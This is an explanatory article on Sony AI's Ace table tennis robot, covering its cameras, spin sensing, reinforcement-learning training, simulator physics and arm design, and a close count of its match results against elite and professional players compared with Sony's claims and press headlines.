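# Sony AI's Ace table tennis robot and the claim that it follows Deep Blue and AlphaGo

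## What was claimed for Ace, and what the claim needs to be true

On 22 April 2026 Sony AI, Sony's artificial intelligence research arm, announced that its robot Ace could beat strong human players at table tennis. The paper on Ace appeared the same day on the cover of *Nature*. In the announcement, Sony AI (2026) said that no earlier robot had reached "human, expert-level play in a commonly played competitive sport", and presented the result as a step beyond the programs that had already outplayed people at chess and Go. Some reporters then named the earlier machines as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the best Go players in 2016.

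Ace is a single arm with a racket at its tip, standing at one end of a full-size table in Sony's Tokyo headquarters. Sony AI's project page, *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*, lists eight joints, two that slide and six that rotate, and a cup to hold the ball for serves, since Ace has no free hand to toss it. Nine cameras around the court find the ball's position, and three more camera units measure its spin. A neural network turns those measurements into movements of the arm. The network learned its strokes in a simulated game through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn more of a numerical reward. Sony's engineers then ran the trained network on the real arm.

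### The game

Each point in table tennis begins with a serve. The server tosses the ball and strikes it so that it bounces once on the server's side, clears the net and bounces on the other side. In the rally that follows, the players hit the ball back and forth until one of them misses it, hits it into the net or sends it past the table. A game goes to 11 points. A player wins a match by winning most of a fixed number of games, such as two of three.

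Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026), the journal's press release, explains that Ace played two matches against professionals in April 2025, lost both and won one game. At least one reporter confused games with matches. In *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players*, Bezmalinović wrote for the German technology site heise that Ace had won one of seven matches.

Both speed and spin make the ball hard to return. Sony AI puts its speed at more than 20 metres per second and its spin at more than 160 revolutions per second. At 20 metres per second, ignoring air drag, a ball would cross the 2.74-metre table in about 0.14 seconds. Spin bends its path during that time and changes how it comes off the racket. With topspin, the top of the ball turns in the direction of flight and the air pushes the ball downward. A player can therefore hit very hard and still land it on the table, and it jumps upward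 off the opponent's racket. Backspin, which comes from a slicing stroke, turns the ball the other way, so it floats in the air and tends to drop into the net off the receiver's racket. A knuckle ball has almost no spin. Players usually use it to deceive, because a server can make much the same motion as for heavy spin and catch the receiver with the racket at the wrong angle.

The knuckle serve had another use against Ace. Rui Takenaka, who has both won and lost matches against the robot, said that when he served with complicated spin, the ball came back with complicated spin, but a knuckle serve brought a simpler return that he could attack with his next stroke (Dunham, 2026, reporting for Reuters).

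### How much people claimed

The paper makes the most cautious version of the claim, describing Ace as the first known autonomous system in the real world that can compete with elite table tennis players, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. Nature Asia went slightly further, describing a system "capable of outperforming elite table tennis players", but reported Ace's two defeats by professionals in the same text.

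In Sony's tests, an "elite" player is a competitor who has over ten years' experience and trains about 20 hours a week but is not a professional. Professionals, who compete in a professional league or hold (or recently held) a world ranking, are in a higher category. The paper's claim that the robot beat elite players therefore does not mean that it beat players at the very top of the game, though "elite" suggests that in ordinary sports writing.

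Sony's announcement claimed more than the paper. The company called Ace competitive with professionals as well as elite players, and it measured the achievement against commonly played sports in general, while the paper's claim was limited to table tennis. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, made a still broader claim. He called Ace a landmark in AI research because it showed, for the first time, that an AI system could perceive, reason and act effectively in complex and rapidly changing real environments. The evidence for this general claim comes from one game, on a court that Sony had equipped with its own cameras.

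Stone also said, in Sony AI's blog post *Inside Project Ace* (2026), that Ace "takes its place in a series of AI landmarks". The post lists these as Deep Blue, AlphaGo, GT Sophy (Sony's program for the racing video game *Gran Turismo*) and Ace, so two of the four are Sony's. It misdates Deep Blue's win to 1998 instead of 1997. Stone conceded in the same post that "some people are still better than this system", and that Ace had not reached the level of world champions.

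The big news agencies claimed little beyond the results. O'Brien (2026), in *Meet ‘Ace,’ the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong*, wrote for the Associated Press that Ace was giving elite players a hard time and "sometimes defeating them", and that advances in AI were making robots more agile. Dunham also wrote "sometimes defeating". Both attributed the claim of a first to Sony's side.

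Headline writers tended to drop the "sometimes". Ada Derana in Sri Lanka ran the Reuters story as *Ping-pong robot Ace makes history by beating top-level human players* (2026). Walia (2026) and Griffiths (2026) both reported Ace's two losses to professionals, but their headlines were *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players* and *Table tennis playing robot annihilates elite players with 'impossible move'*. Griffiths, writing for the British channel GB News, also reported that Ace's makers believe their feat stands alongside those of Deep Blue and AlphaGo. The boldest headline, TechRadar's *It totally blew my mind*, described the robot as playing "better than the pros". The exclamation comes from Peter Dürr, who leads the project, but in Sony's blog post he was talking about a training technique.

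Other outlets hedged within a single article. In the subheading of *Watch Sony’s AI Robot Compete With—and Beat—Elite Table Tennis Players*, Gizmodo described Ace as matching some of the best professionals in the world, but a few lines later wrote that it "came up short" against professionals. In *Meet ACE*, written for Euronews, Leistner (2026) asked whether machines were "quietly overtaking us" and answered yes and no.

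In June 2026, seven weeks after the announcement, Sony AI made a stronger claim. Its *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports new matches from February to April 2026 and describes Ace as "capable of consistently outperforming professional players under official competition rules". Miu Hirano, who has two Olympic silver medals in the women's team event and lost to Ace in April 2026, guessed that it could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men. Even that guess, a generous one made after a first encounter, leaves dozens of men ahead of the robot. The June claim also concerns an improved machine and different opponents, so the matches in the *Nature* paper cannot support it.

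These headlines have covered two different claims. One is that a robot sometimes beats experts, which a handful of properly refereed wins establishes, however many matches it loses. The other is that machines are now better than people at table tennis. For that to be true, Ace would have to win most of its matches against the strongest players, and keep winning once they had learned how it plays. Evidence for the first claim is only weak support for the second, since a good university player may occasionally beat a professional without university players being better than professionals. Sony's June wording falls somewhere between the two claims, and its truth depends on Ace's win rate against a stated group of professionals.

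### Why board games came first

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world chess champion, mainly by searching through huge numbers of possible move sequences and scoring the positions they led to. That method worked poorly for Go, because each turn offers far more moves than in chess and programmers could not write a good rule for scoring a position. AlphaGo addressed this with neural networks that had learned from human games and from play against itself to pick out promising moves and judge positions. It beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with many international titles. In both matches, a person made the machine's moves on the board.

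Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had described that division of labour in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. People now call this Moravec's paradox. Moravec (1991) restated it in *The Universal Robot* with examples from robotics and computer chess. When researchers in the early 1970s attached cameras and arms to their reasoning programs, the best of the resulting robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Carnegie Mellon had since produced two chess computers that ranked among the world's top 100 players, but a person had to type in the moves, and a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would still have been complex and unreliable.

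To estimate the size of the gap, Moravec compared the circuits in the human retina that detect edges and motion with computer vision programs that do a similar job. He calculated that matching the retina would take a billion computations per second, about the power of a leading supercomputer of the time. Scaling up, he estimated ten trillion for the whole brain. By his reckoning, the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, roughly level in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world. He attributed this to evolution. Our ancestors depended on seeing and moving to survive for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so we are not especially good at it, and we had nothing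 to compare ourselves with until computers arrived.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects most of this. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he points out that nobody has tested the paradox, and argues that it looks true because of the tasks researchers choose to discuss. Tic-tac-toe is easy for both people and machines, so it interests no one. Predicting stock prices is hard for both, so there is little progress to discuss. When researchers leave out both kinds of task, the remaining ones seem to show that what is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa. He adds that computer vision was a standard illustration of the paradox until deep learning transformed the field around 2012.

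This seems right as an objection to using the paradox for forecasts. Still, chess programs did reach the top while robots struggled with the pieces, which is why a robot that wins at a fast sport seems to fill a gap. But expert table tennis doesn't fit the paradox well. The tasks Moravec described as hard for machines were things a small child does without effort, while Sony's elite players had trained for more than ten years. Table tennis also has a standard table, a standard ball and a complete set of rules. In that respect it is more like chess than like tidying a kitchen, though the machine has to see and move for itself.

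### What would have to be true

Sony's claim bundles together several matters that need different evidence.

- How well does Ace play? "Expert-level" means little without a stated class of opponent and a win rate against it, and the results of April 2025 have to stay separate from those of the later, improved robot.
- Was the contest fair? Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, told O'Brien that a superhuman table tennis machine is "very easy" to build if it may simply fire the ball back faster than anyone can return it, and that Sony wanted to win by actually playing the game. John Billingsley, who helped start robot table tennis contests in 1983, replied that Sony had still used "sledgehammer techniques", with vision that a two-eyed human can hardly match.
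- Was it first? That turns on the phrase "commonly played competitive sport". Three days before the announcement a humanoid robot in Beijing ran a half-marathon faster than the human world record, and plenty of people race over that distance. Ace's first matches against elite players came a year earlier, and a runner does not have to return an opponent's shots, but Sony did not write that condition into its claim.
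- Does it resemble the wins of Deep Blue and AlphaGo? The likeness could lie in the rank of the beaten opponents, in the terms of the match, or in what the methods led to afterwards, and Ace may do well on one of these and badly on another.
- Does it show that robots have become agile? Agility here means how fast and precisely a robot can move in response to events it could not know in advance. Factory robots are already very fast, as Spranger said, but they repeat the same trajectory over and over.
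- Does it show that they have become adaptable? Adaptability is how well a robot copes with change, whether in one shot, in an opponent, over a match or in the task itself. Dürr told Dunham that professionals are very good at adapting to their opponents and finding weaknesses, and that his team is still working on this. A robot could be agile without being adaptable: it might reach a ball that clips the net and still give the same weak reply to every knuckle serve.

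## How Ace sees the ball, chooses a stroke and moves

Suppose an opponent hits a hard topspin drive at Ace. The ball leaves the racket at 20 metres per second, spinning 100 times a second, and with air drag it takes about 0.16 seconds to travel the length of the table. In that time Ace has to find the ball, measure its spin, predict its path after the bounce and meet it with its racket at the right angle and speed.

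### Finding the ball

Nine frame cameras, the ordinary kind that record whole images, film the court from different positions at 200 pictures a second. One picture shows only that the ball lies somewhere on a straight line from the camera, not how far away it is. A camera in another position gives a second line, so Ace can locate the ball by triangulation, finding the point where the two lines cross.

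In practice the lines narrowly miss each other, because no camera finds the centre of the ball perfectly. The usual solution is to pick the point that lies closest to all the lines at once. If the cameras stand at positions c₁, c₂ and so on, and their lines of sight run in directions d₁, d₂ and so on (each a vector of length one), the computer looks for the point x that makes this sum as small as possible:

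Σᵢ ‖(x − cᵢ) − ((x − cᵢ)·dᵢ) dᵢ‖²

Each term is the squared distance from x to one camera's line. Two cameras would be enough in principle. With nine, small errors tend to average out, and enough views remain when the arm or the player blocks some.

Sony AI puts the accuracy of the ball's measured position at the millimetre level. This requires the cameras to take their pictures at the same instant. A ball travelling at 20 metres per second moves two centimetres in a thousandth of a second, so two cameras that far out of step would record it in positions two centimetres apart. Comparing successive positions, which are ten centimetres apart at this speed, gives the ball's velocity.

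Walia wrote that the nine cameras also track the opponent and the opponent's racket. Sony's own descriptions mention only the ball, and Dürr said that the system needs an estimate of the ball's position and spin. If these accounts from Sony and Dürr are complete, Ace does not use the opponent's swing, which gives human players much of their earliest information about a shot.

### Reading the spin

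A camera that takes 200 pictures a second is poorly suited to measuring heavy spin. A ball spinning 160 times a second makes four-fifths of a turn between pictures, which looks the same as a fifth of a turn in the other direction. The computer could therefore mistake extreme topspin for moderate backspin. The same effect makes car wheels seem to turn backwards on film.

Ace therefore uses three event-based sensors to measure spin. Each pixel in these camera chips sends a signal when its brightness changes, and the chip never records a whole frame. As the white ball spins, the edges of its dark logo produce a steady stream of signals. Sony says the sensors' timing is finer than a millisecond.

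The ball is only 40 millimetres across, so the sensor needs a close-up view. A telephoto lens provides one, but its field of view is so narrow that a flying ball would leave it almost at once. Each sensor therefore receives its view of the ball from mirrors that pan and tilt, according to Sony AI's announcement. A mirror is much lighter than a camera, and a motor can turn it fast enough to follow the ball. The tunable lens refocuses as the ball comes closer.

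Any mark on a spinning ball travels in a circle around the spin axis. The circle's position gives the axis and the time the mark takes to go round gives the rate, so following the ball's logo through part of a turn is enough to find both. A mark at position r from the ball's centre moves at velocity ω × r, where the vector ω points along the axis and has a length equal to the spin rate in radians per second. Circuit Digest's *AI Robot Outplays Elite Table Tennis Players With Its 20-ms Reaction Time* describes the same two outputs, axis and magnitude, which Ace obtains while the ball is in flight.

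The method fails when the logo is on the far side of the ball, and for some spins it stays there. Using three units in different places makes it more likely that at least one can see the logo.

The University of Tübingen's *Table Tennis Robot* followed the ball's printed logo to measure spin before Ace did, filming it at 380 frames a second. One version found the logo by subtracting the background from the picture, and another used a neural network to estimate which way it was facing. Ace measures spin up to 700 times a second, or more than four times per turn for a ball spinning at 160 revolutions per second. A robot can also work out spin from the curve of the ball's path, but only after the ball has flown far enough to curve.

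Ace measures the ball's spin directly, so a knuckle ball should not deceive it the way it deceives a person who judges spin by the server's motion. Takenaka did not suggest that Ace had misread his knuckle serves, which is consistent with this.

### How old the information is

Sony AI reports that Ace takes 10.2 milliseconds to estimate the ball's position, during which the ball keeps moving. The end-to-end latency, which includes both this perception latency and the robot's response, is 20.2 milliseconds. Sony's figure for elite human players is roughly 230 milliseconds.

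At 20 metres per second, the ball travels 40 centimetres in Ace's reaction time of 20.2 milliseconds. In a human player's 230 milliseconds it would travel 4.6 metres, well over the length of the table. A person who waited to see the ball before moving would miss every hard drive, so good players start to move earlier, based on the opponent's body and racket. This makes the difference in how prepared the two sides are when the ball arrives smaller than the elevenfold difference in reaction time. The reaction time also excludes the swing, because Ace's arm still has to reach the ball after it starts to respond.

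### How the network learned its strokes

"There's no way to program a robot by hand to play table tennis," Dürr told O'Brien. Sony AI instead trained Ace with reinforcement learning, and engineers call the resulting network the policy.

At each step t of the training, the policy receives an observation oₜ, made up of sensor readings, and picks an action aₜ. The simulator moves everything forward a little and gives back a reward rₜ. A table tennis robot might get some reward for touching the ball and more for landing it on the far side of the table. Training adjusts the policy's internal weights, written θ, so as to make the expected total as large as possible:

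J(θ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

E stands for the average over many attempts, and γ is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count less.

The difficulty is that the most important reward comes late. When the ball lands, the swing is already over, and it consisted of many small movements. Some of them helped and others may have done harm. Actor-critic methods deal with this by training a second network, the critic, alongside the policy (the actor). The critic, written Q(s, a), predicts how much reward will follow if the robot takes action a in situation s. Training pulls each prediction towards the reward that actually came plus the critic's prediction for the next step:

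Q(sₜ, aₜ) → rₜ + γ Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)

Training then adjusts the policy π to raise the average value of Q(s, π(o)), the critic's score for the actions the policy chooses. The critic scores each small movement, so feedback does not have to wait until the ball lands. Working systems usually add further terms to this textbook objective.

In the last expression, the critic receives s and the policy receives o. The state s is the exact position, speed and spin of the ball, which is available only in simulation. On a real court, Ace has only the observations o, which are noisy and about ten milliseconds old. Sony's team gave the exact state only to the critic, which is why they call it a privileged critic, and trained the policy on the kind of readings it would get on court. To score well with a critic that uses the exact state, the policy has to make the most of its poorer data. It learned to combine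 the different sensors and anticipate the ball's path, although nobody had programmed it to do either. The critic is used only during training, so Ace does not need the exact state in a match.

Dürr had seen a version of this work in GT Sophy, Sony's racing program, but did not believe it would carry over to a physical machine until the team's internal experiments showed that it did.

Sony's announcement calls the method "model-free" and adds that Ace makes decisions "without reliance on pre-programmed models". Live Science's *Watch an AI-powered table tennis robot beat elite players* correctly explains that "model-free" means the program learns directly from its interactions, without first building a predictive model. But Sony's second phrase is misleading, because the simulator in which Ace learned consists largely of physical models written by engineers. Huxiu's *从打球机器人看Physical AI路线之争*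 (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site on robots that play ball games, makes the same objection. It argues that physical models have moved from the robot's control loop into its training, and that Ace still depends on simulation, state estimation and constrained optimisation. Sony's engineers seem to agree, since they describe accurate modelling of the robot's dynamics as a prerequisite for the approach.

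### Did Ace practise against itself?

Accounts differ on whether Ace trained by playing against itself. Spranger said in Sony's blog post that "the robot plays against itself to improve", and Walia wrote of millions of virtual rallies, "including self-play". If they are right, Ace learned much as AlphaGo did, by playing against a copy of itself.

Dürr put it differently, telling Dunham that Ace does not learn from watching humans but "is trained by itself in simulation". That could mean that Ace plays against a copy of itself, but it describes a robot practising alone at least as well.

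Sony's technical descriptions point to the second reading. According to the project page, simulated practice starts from moments recorded in human play, so the simulator sends the robot a ball like one a person once hit, and the robot learns to return it. In its June post, Sony AI writes that it later added shots from the April 2025 matches and from internal sessions with professionals, and that Ace has to play stronger and stronger people to gather experience of how they play. A program that learned by self-play would hardly need this, because its opponent would improve along with it. Ace may also have done some self-play, but simulated balls modelled on human shots fit the technical accounts much better than full games between two copies of Ace.

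A simulator can produce any ball that physics allows, but most of those balls never occur in a match, so using human shots avoids wasted practice. However, Ace may be badly prepared for a kind of shot that nobody has yet played against it. Dürr's remark about not watching humans is still true of Ace's strokes, which it found by trial and error, but people determined what it practised against.

### The simulated ball

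The accuracy of the simulation limits how well a policy trained this way can play. Sony's simulator has separate models for the ball's flight, its bounce on the table and its contact with the racket.

In flight, three things change the ball's velocity v: gravity, drag and spin. The basic equation is

dv/dt = g − D|v|v + M(ω × v)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. The drag term points against the motion and grows with the square of the speed. D equals ρCA/2m, where ρ is the density of the air, C the drag coefficient, A the ball's cross-sectional area and m its mass. The last term is the Magnus effect, the push that a spinning ball gets from the air, and M sets its strength. It acts at right angles to both the spin axis and the direction of flight, so topspin bends the ball's path down and sidespin bends it left or right.

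Drag slows a table tennis ball quickly because the ball is so light. A 2.7-gram ball with a typical drag coefficient of 0.4, flying at 20 metres per second, slows at about 45 metres per second squared, more than four times the acceleration of gravity. It loses roughly a quarter of its speed over the length of the table.

The simplest model of the bounce reverses the ball's vertical motion and multiplies its vertical speed by a fixed fraction, the coefficient of restitution. Under the rules, a ball dropped onto the table from 30 centimetres must rise to about 23, which makes the coefficient about 0.88. Friction also changes the ball's forward speed and spin, depending on how the bottom of the ball slides over the surface. With enough topspin, the bottom moves backwards across the table and friction pushes the ball forward, whereas with backspin friction slows it sharply.

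Racket contact follows the same principles but is harder to model, because the rubber stretches and grips, the racket is moving, and contact lasts only about a thousandth of a second. Small errors in the assumed properties of the rubber lead to large errors in the ball's predicted path. For this and the other models, Sony uses an analytical formula to make a first estimate. A machine learning model trained on measurements of real balls then predicts the formula's error and corrects the estimate.

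Huxiu adds that Ace's training also randomises the physical values for racket contact, changing them from one simulated attempt to the next so that the policy does not depend on any single value. The article gives figures for another project, LATENT, in which a humanoid robot learned to play tennis and the developers varied the coefficient of restitution between 0.71 and 0.79. An engineer still has to know enough physics to choose the range.

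### Smashes that flew too long

The simulator was wrong about very fast shots. Dürr explained in Sony's blog post that as the robot hit harder smashes, the team found that the flight model overestimated drag. Simulated smashes therefore slowed down too much and dropped too early. The policy had learned to hit smashes that landed on the simulated table, but some of them went past the end of the real one.

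Even a modest error in the drag coefficient can lose points. With a coefficient of 0.4, a smash that leaves the racket at 20 metres per second travels about 2.59 metres in 0.15 seconds. If the true coefficient is a fifth lower, it travels about 2.66 metres. The extra seven centimetres matter only if the shot is aimed near the edge of the table, as more and more of Ace's shots were.

Nobody noticed this earlier because nobody had hit the ball that hard in Ace's tests, and slower balls gave the engineers no information about drag at high speed. The simulator and the robot improved in turns. Better cameras gave cleaner data, which made the simulator better. A robot trained in the better simulator could keep up with faster players, whose shots then gave the engineers new data.

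The policy moved from the simulator to the real arm without further training. Roboticists call this simulation-to-real transfer, and it often fails because a network can depend on details that are true only in the simulation. The drag error is a mild example, since it spoiled one kind of shot but left the rest of Ace's game usable.

### Picking a shot

Ace also has to choose what kind of shot to play to return the topspin drive. Stone divides the game into skill (how to move the joints and produce spin or power), tactics (where and how hard to hit within a rally) and strategy (how to plan a match). He said the *Nature* paper is mainly about skill, to which most of the reinforcement learning was applied, and that tactics and strategy could still be improved.

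The program that selects Ace's shots is simple. For each shot, it samples a skill, such as a certain type of spin, and passes it to the policy to carry out. In April 2025 it did this by drawing from a bank of separately trained networks. Sony says the sampling is meant to vary the shots so that opponents cannot predict them. This is a reasonable way to be unpredictable, but it does not identify which shot a particular opponent will find hardest.

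Ace keeps correcting its movement during the swing. Sony says the control cycle runs at 1 kHz, while Walia wrote that Ace recalculates its trajectory every few tens of milliseconds. These could both be true, because many robots use a slower program to decide on the movement and a faster one to make the motors follow it. The constrained optimisation that Huxiu mentions would fit between the two. But Sony's project page gives the 1 kHz figure for the policy itself.

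Training also left Ace with a tendency, which its makers dislike, to hit the ball sooner after the bounce than people do, even when it would do better to step back and wait. Dürr said that this "just emerged" and may limit the range of shots Ace can play.

Ace can prepare its serves entirely in advance, because a serve is the only stroke that does not depend on what the opponent has just done. Sony's team built a library of serves with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm started with many candidate motions, kept those that gave the ball a lot of speed and spin, and combined and altered them to produce the next generation. The engineers then tested the best serves on the real arm and discarded any that failed.

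### The arm

Ace's two sliding joints move the arm quickly from side to side, in place of a player's footwork. Its six rotating joints swing and angle the racket.

Dürr told Dunham that competitive shots require at least eight joints: three for the racket's position, two for its orientation and three for the speed and strength of the shot. Orientation needs only two because the racket is flat, and rotating it in the plane of its face does not change which way the face points. No joint is used only for speed, and an arm with five joints could also swing. But it would usually have only a few ways to put the racket in a given place at a given angle, and it might be unable to swing hard in the right direction from any of them. With three more joints, the arm can reach the same point in many different postures and use one that allows a strong stroke.

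The arm has to be light so that the motors can accelerate it quickly, and stiff because a racket that is still vibrating when it meets the ball will send the ball the wrong way. The easiest way to stiffen a part is to add metal, which makes it heavier. Sony therefore used topology optimisation, in which a computer works out where a part carries little load and removes material there. Stiffness also matters for training, because the simulator can predict how a rigid arm will respond to a command, while a flexible arm is much harder to model.

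Dürr sees this as the main difference between Ace and earlier projects, which often had good cameras but used robots they could buy ready-made.

Many table tennis strokes pass within a few centimetres of the table. To return a short backspin ball, for example, a player has to reach over the table and brush underneath the ball. Walia explains that Ace plans its movements to avoid hitting the table or itself. Because a robot this fast could also injure someone, its early opponents wore helmets, pads and glasses. Players stopped wearing some of this gear as Sony tested the robot further and obtained safety certification.

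### What changed for the 2026 matches

After submitting the *Nature* paper, Sony's team changed nearly every part of the system, as detailed in the June post. The 2025 network sizes in the table are worked back from the growth factors that Sony published.

| Part | April 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rally control | A bank of separate networks | One network with nine skills |
| Policy | About 2 million weights | About 4.5 million |
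| Critic | About 6 million weights | About 51.5 million |
| Search for serves | Genetic algorithm | Bayesian optimisation |
| Ball detection | About 10 ms | 8.5 ms |

The nine skills combine three places to aim (left, middle and right) with three spin options (topspin, backspin and whichever the policy selects). Ace still samples from them to vary its play, so the upgrade improved its set of shots but not how it chooses among them.

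The critic grew far more than the policy, which is reasonable because the critic is used only in training, where it can run more slowly, while the policy must produce an output within milliseconds during a rally. Sony reports that the larger networks earned substantially more reward in simulation.

Adding shots by professionals to the practice created a new problem, since faster balls left the robot less time to get into position. The engineers responded with an additional reward, which has roughly this form:

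extra reward ∝ dexterity × (time from bounce to hit) / (distance the base moves between bounce and hit)

Dexterity here means how freely the arm can move in its posture when it hits the ball. The fraction is large when the base hardly moves after the bounce, which requires the robot to be in place before the bounce. The robot therefore gets more reward if it anticipates where the ball is going. It also gets more if it waits longer after the bounce, which should counter its habit of hitting early. Miu Hirano's description of her match in April 2026 suggests that the new reward had an effect. She said the robot moves ahead quickly, stops and then hits, as the strongest human players do, and that this made its shots hard to predict.

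The new search for serves builds a statistical model of what makes a serve competitive and uses it to decide which motions to try next. It favours motions that the model predicts will be good and those unlike any tried so far, so it wastes fewer attempts than a genetic algorithm. The engineers also stopped assuming that the ball always leaves the cup the same way and tested each serve in simulation with a range of tosses. Far fewer serves then failed on the real arm. They also mirrored every serve, which allowed Ace to serve from either side of the court.

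Sony used data from the new matches to revise the models of flight, table bounce and racket contact, changing both the formulas and the learned corrections. Sony does not say whether this fixed the overlong smashes, which Dürr still described as a problem in April 2026.

Sony AI made the robot's base more than four kilograms lighter and put stronger motors in the first two joints. The second joint's acceleration increased the most, which let Ace put more spin on the ball. The faster ball detection saves less than two milliseconds, during which a ball at 20 metres per second moves about three centimetres.

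Because Sony made all these changes together, its match results cannot show which of them mattered most.

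## Counting the matches: whom Ace beat and how often

Sony has published results from three rounds of matches, played in April 2025, December 2025 and February to April 2026. Its engineers improved Ace between rounds, and most of the opponents were new each time.

| Round | Opponents | Matches Ace won | Games Ace won | Where published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Five elite players | 3 of 5 | 7 of 13 | *Nature* |
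| April 2025 | Two professionals | 0 of 2 | 1 of 7 | *Nature* |
| December 2025 | Two new elite players | Beat both | No figures | Sony's April announcement |
| December 2025 | Two new professionals | Beat one | No figures | Sony's April announcement |
| February to April 2026 | Eight professionals | 17 of 24 | 37 of 53 | Sony's June post |

Only the April 2025 results have passed peer review. Sony reported all later results without it.

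### April 2025

The profiles on Sony AI's *Ace Research Project* page identify the five elite players as Akito Saeki, Riki Abe, Mizuki Akagawa, Miyu Sasaki and Miyuki Igarashi. Akagawa had played Ace before that month. The two professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, play in Japan's professional league, according to Nature Asia.

The game totals come from *AI robot developed by "Sony AI" defeats table tennis players* (2026), a Japan Science and Technology Agency news item, which also reports that all five elite players had competed in national tournaments. The totals show how close the matches were. Ace won seven games and lost six. Six of those wins came in the three best-of-three matches it won, so it took one game in its two defeats. It lost four games in those defeats and two in matches that it won, so three of the five matches went to a deciding third game. Ace would have won four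 matches if it had won all three deciding games, and one if it had lost them all.

The matches against professionals must have been longer than best of three, because Ace played seven games in two matches and two best-of-three matches last at most six. Ace lost six of the games and both matches, which fits a best-of-five format with scores of 0–3 and 1–3. In 2026 Sony used best of three for professionals as well. A shorter match slightly helps the weaker side. If games are independent, a player who wins 40% of them would win about 35% of best-of-three matches and 32% of best-of-five matches.

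According to Sony AI's announcement, Ace won 16 points directly from serves against the elite players, who together won eight from theirs. Eight extra points over 13 games is a modest advantage, though it could easily have decided one of the closer games.

### December 2025

According to the announcement, Ace played four new opponents in December, two elite players and two professionals, and lost only to one of the professionals. Dunham names Mayuka Taira, a former US Open women's singles finalist, as one professional whom Ace beat. Sony's project page lists only one other professional for December, Kazuhiro Yoshimura, so he must have been the one who beat Ace.

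According to Sony's June post, Ace first won a "game" against a professional in December. "Game" must mean a match here, because Ace had already won a game against a professional in April.

The December count also seems to be incomplete. Sony's project page lists six people for that tournament: the two professionals; Honoka Nozaki and Haruki Maehara, who were playing Ace for the first time; and Saeki and Rui Takenaka, who had both played it before. The announcement's two "new" elite players must be Nozaki and Maehara. Saeki certainly played, since the photograph in O'Brien's article shows him in a December match, but Sony has not published his result or Takenaka's. If each of the six played one match, Ace could have won anywhere from three to five of them.

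The missing matches are the ones in which the human already knew what Ace could do. Sony may have left them out to keep the results comparable, since a first meeting is a cleaner test of the robot. Takenaka has beaten Ace at least once, though it is not clear when.

### February to April 2026

Sony AI's June post lists the score of every game against eight professionals and a win rate for each session, but no overall total. The results below group the games into best-of-three matches and agree with all nine of Sony's win rates. The world rankings also come from Sony, and men and women are ranked separately.

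| Date (2026) | Opponent | List | Best ranking | Ranking in April 2026 | Matches, Ace first | Games, Ace first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | Nagao | Women | 195 (2017) | None | 3–0 | 6–0 |
| 26 February | Shiomi | Women | 32 (2018) | None | 3–1 | 7–3 |
| 4 March | Ono | Men | 296 (2025) | 357 | 0–3 | 0–6 |
| 18 March | Shiomi | Women | 32 (2018) | None | 2–0 | 4–0 |
| 18 March | Okano | Men | 179 (2026) | 193 | 2–0 | 4–0 |
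| 25 March | Kihara | Women | 13 (2022) | 26 | 3–0 | 6–1 |
| 25 March | Ryuzaki | Men | 99 (2017) | None | 1–2 | 3–4 |
| 25 March | Igarashi | Men | 211 (2026) | 223 | 1–1 | 3–2 |
| 21 April | Hirano | Women | 5 (2017) | 31 | 2–0 | 4–0 |

Ace won 17 of the 24 matches, or 71%, and beat seven of the eight players at least once. The Igarashi in this table is a man who had never played Ace before, so he is not the Miyuki Igarashi who played it in April 2025. The sessions up to 18 March were internal and had no outside umpires. In the four sessions with outside umpires, Ace won seven of ten matches, almost the same as its overall rate.

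Ace won 13 of 14 matches against women but 4 of 10 against men. It won 27 of 31 games against women and 10 of 22 against men.

The men's matches were closer than that makes them look. Over the ten matches Ace actually scored more points than the men did, 196 to 178. Against Ryuzaki it scored 65 points to 54 and still lost two matches of three, because it won its games easily (11–3, 11–2 and 11–5) and lost two of the other four by 11–9. Igarashi won his match against Ace by 11–10 in the deciding game. Shiomi also took a game 11–10 in the one match she won, and with one more point Ace would have won that match in straight games. So two of Ace's seven defeats turned on a single point. (Under the sport's usual rules a game can't end 11–10, because the winner needs a two-point lead.)

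Ono's three wins were much clearer. Ace lost all six games and never scored more than nine points in any of them. Two weeks later it beat Okano, who is ranked 164 places above Ono on the men's list, by four games to none and conceded only 13 points. The June post does not date Sony's upgrades, so the robot may have improved between the matches. Ono's style may also have worked well against Ace, which his ranking would not reflect.

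Sony's April announcement reported that Ace had played three new professionals in March 2026 and "defeated all three players at least once". This fits the session of 25 March, in which Ace won five of eight matches: all three against Kihara, but only two of five against Ryuzaki and Igarashi. "At least once" is accurate, but it doesn't distinguish three wins out of three from one out of three. The announcement did not mention Ono, but it also left out the internal sessions that Ace won, so the omissions did not make Ace's record look better overall.

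The June post describes Ace as able to outperform professionals "consistently". Ace did so against these four women, but Okano was the only man it beat in most of their matches.

Sony AI's *Advancing AI Highlights from June* (2026) repeats the claim that Ace beat seven ranked professionals, but says that the robot in the *Nature* paper "could not yet outplay professionals". Sony does not appear to have announced, in English or Japanese, any match later than the one against Miu Hirano on 21 April 2026, the day before the *Nature* paper came out.

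### How strong were the opponents?

Miyuu Kihara, 26th in the women's list, had the highest current ranking of anyone Ace has beaten. Hirano was 31st in April 2026 but had reached fifth in 2017, and Sony credits her with fifth place in the women's singles at the 2024 Olympics. Both are among the best players in the world by any ordinary standard. Ace won all five matches against them, losing one of the eleven games.

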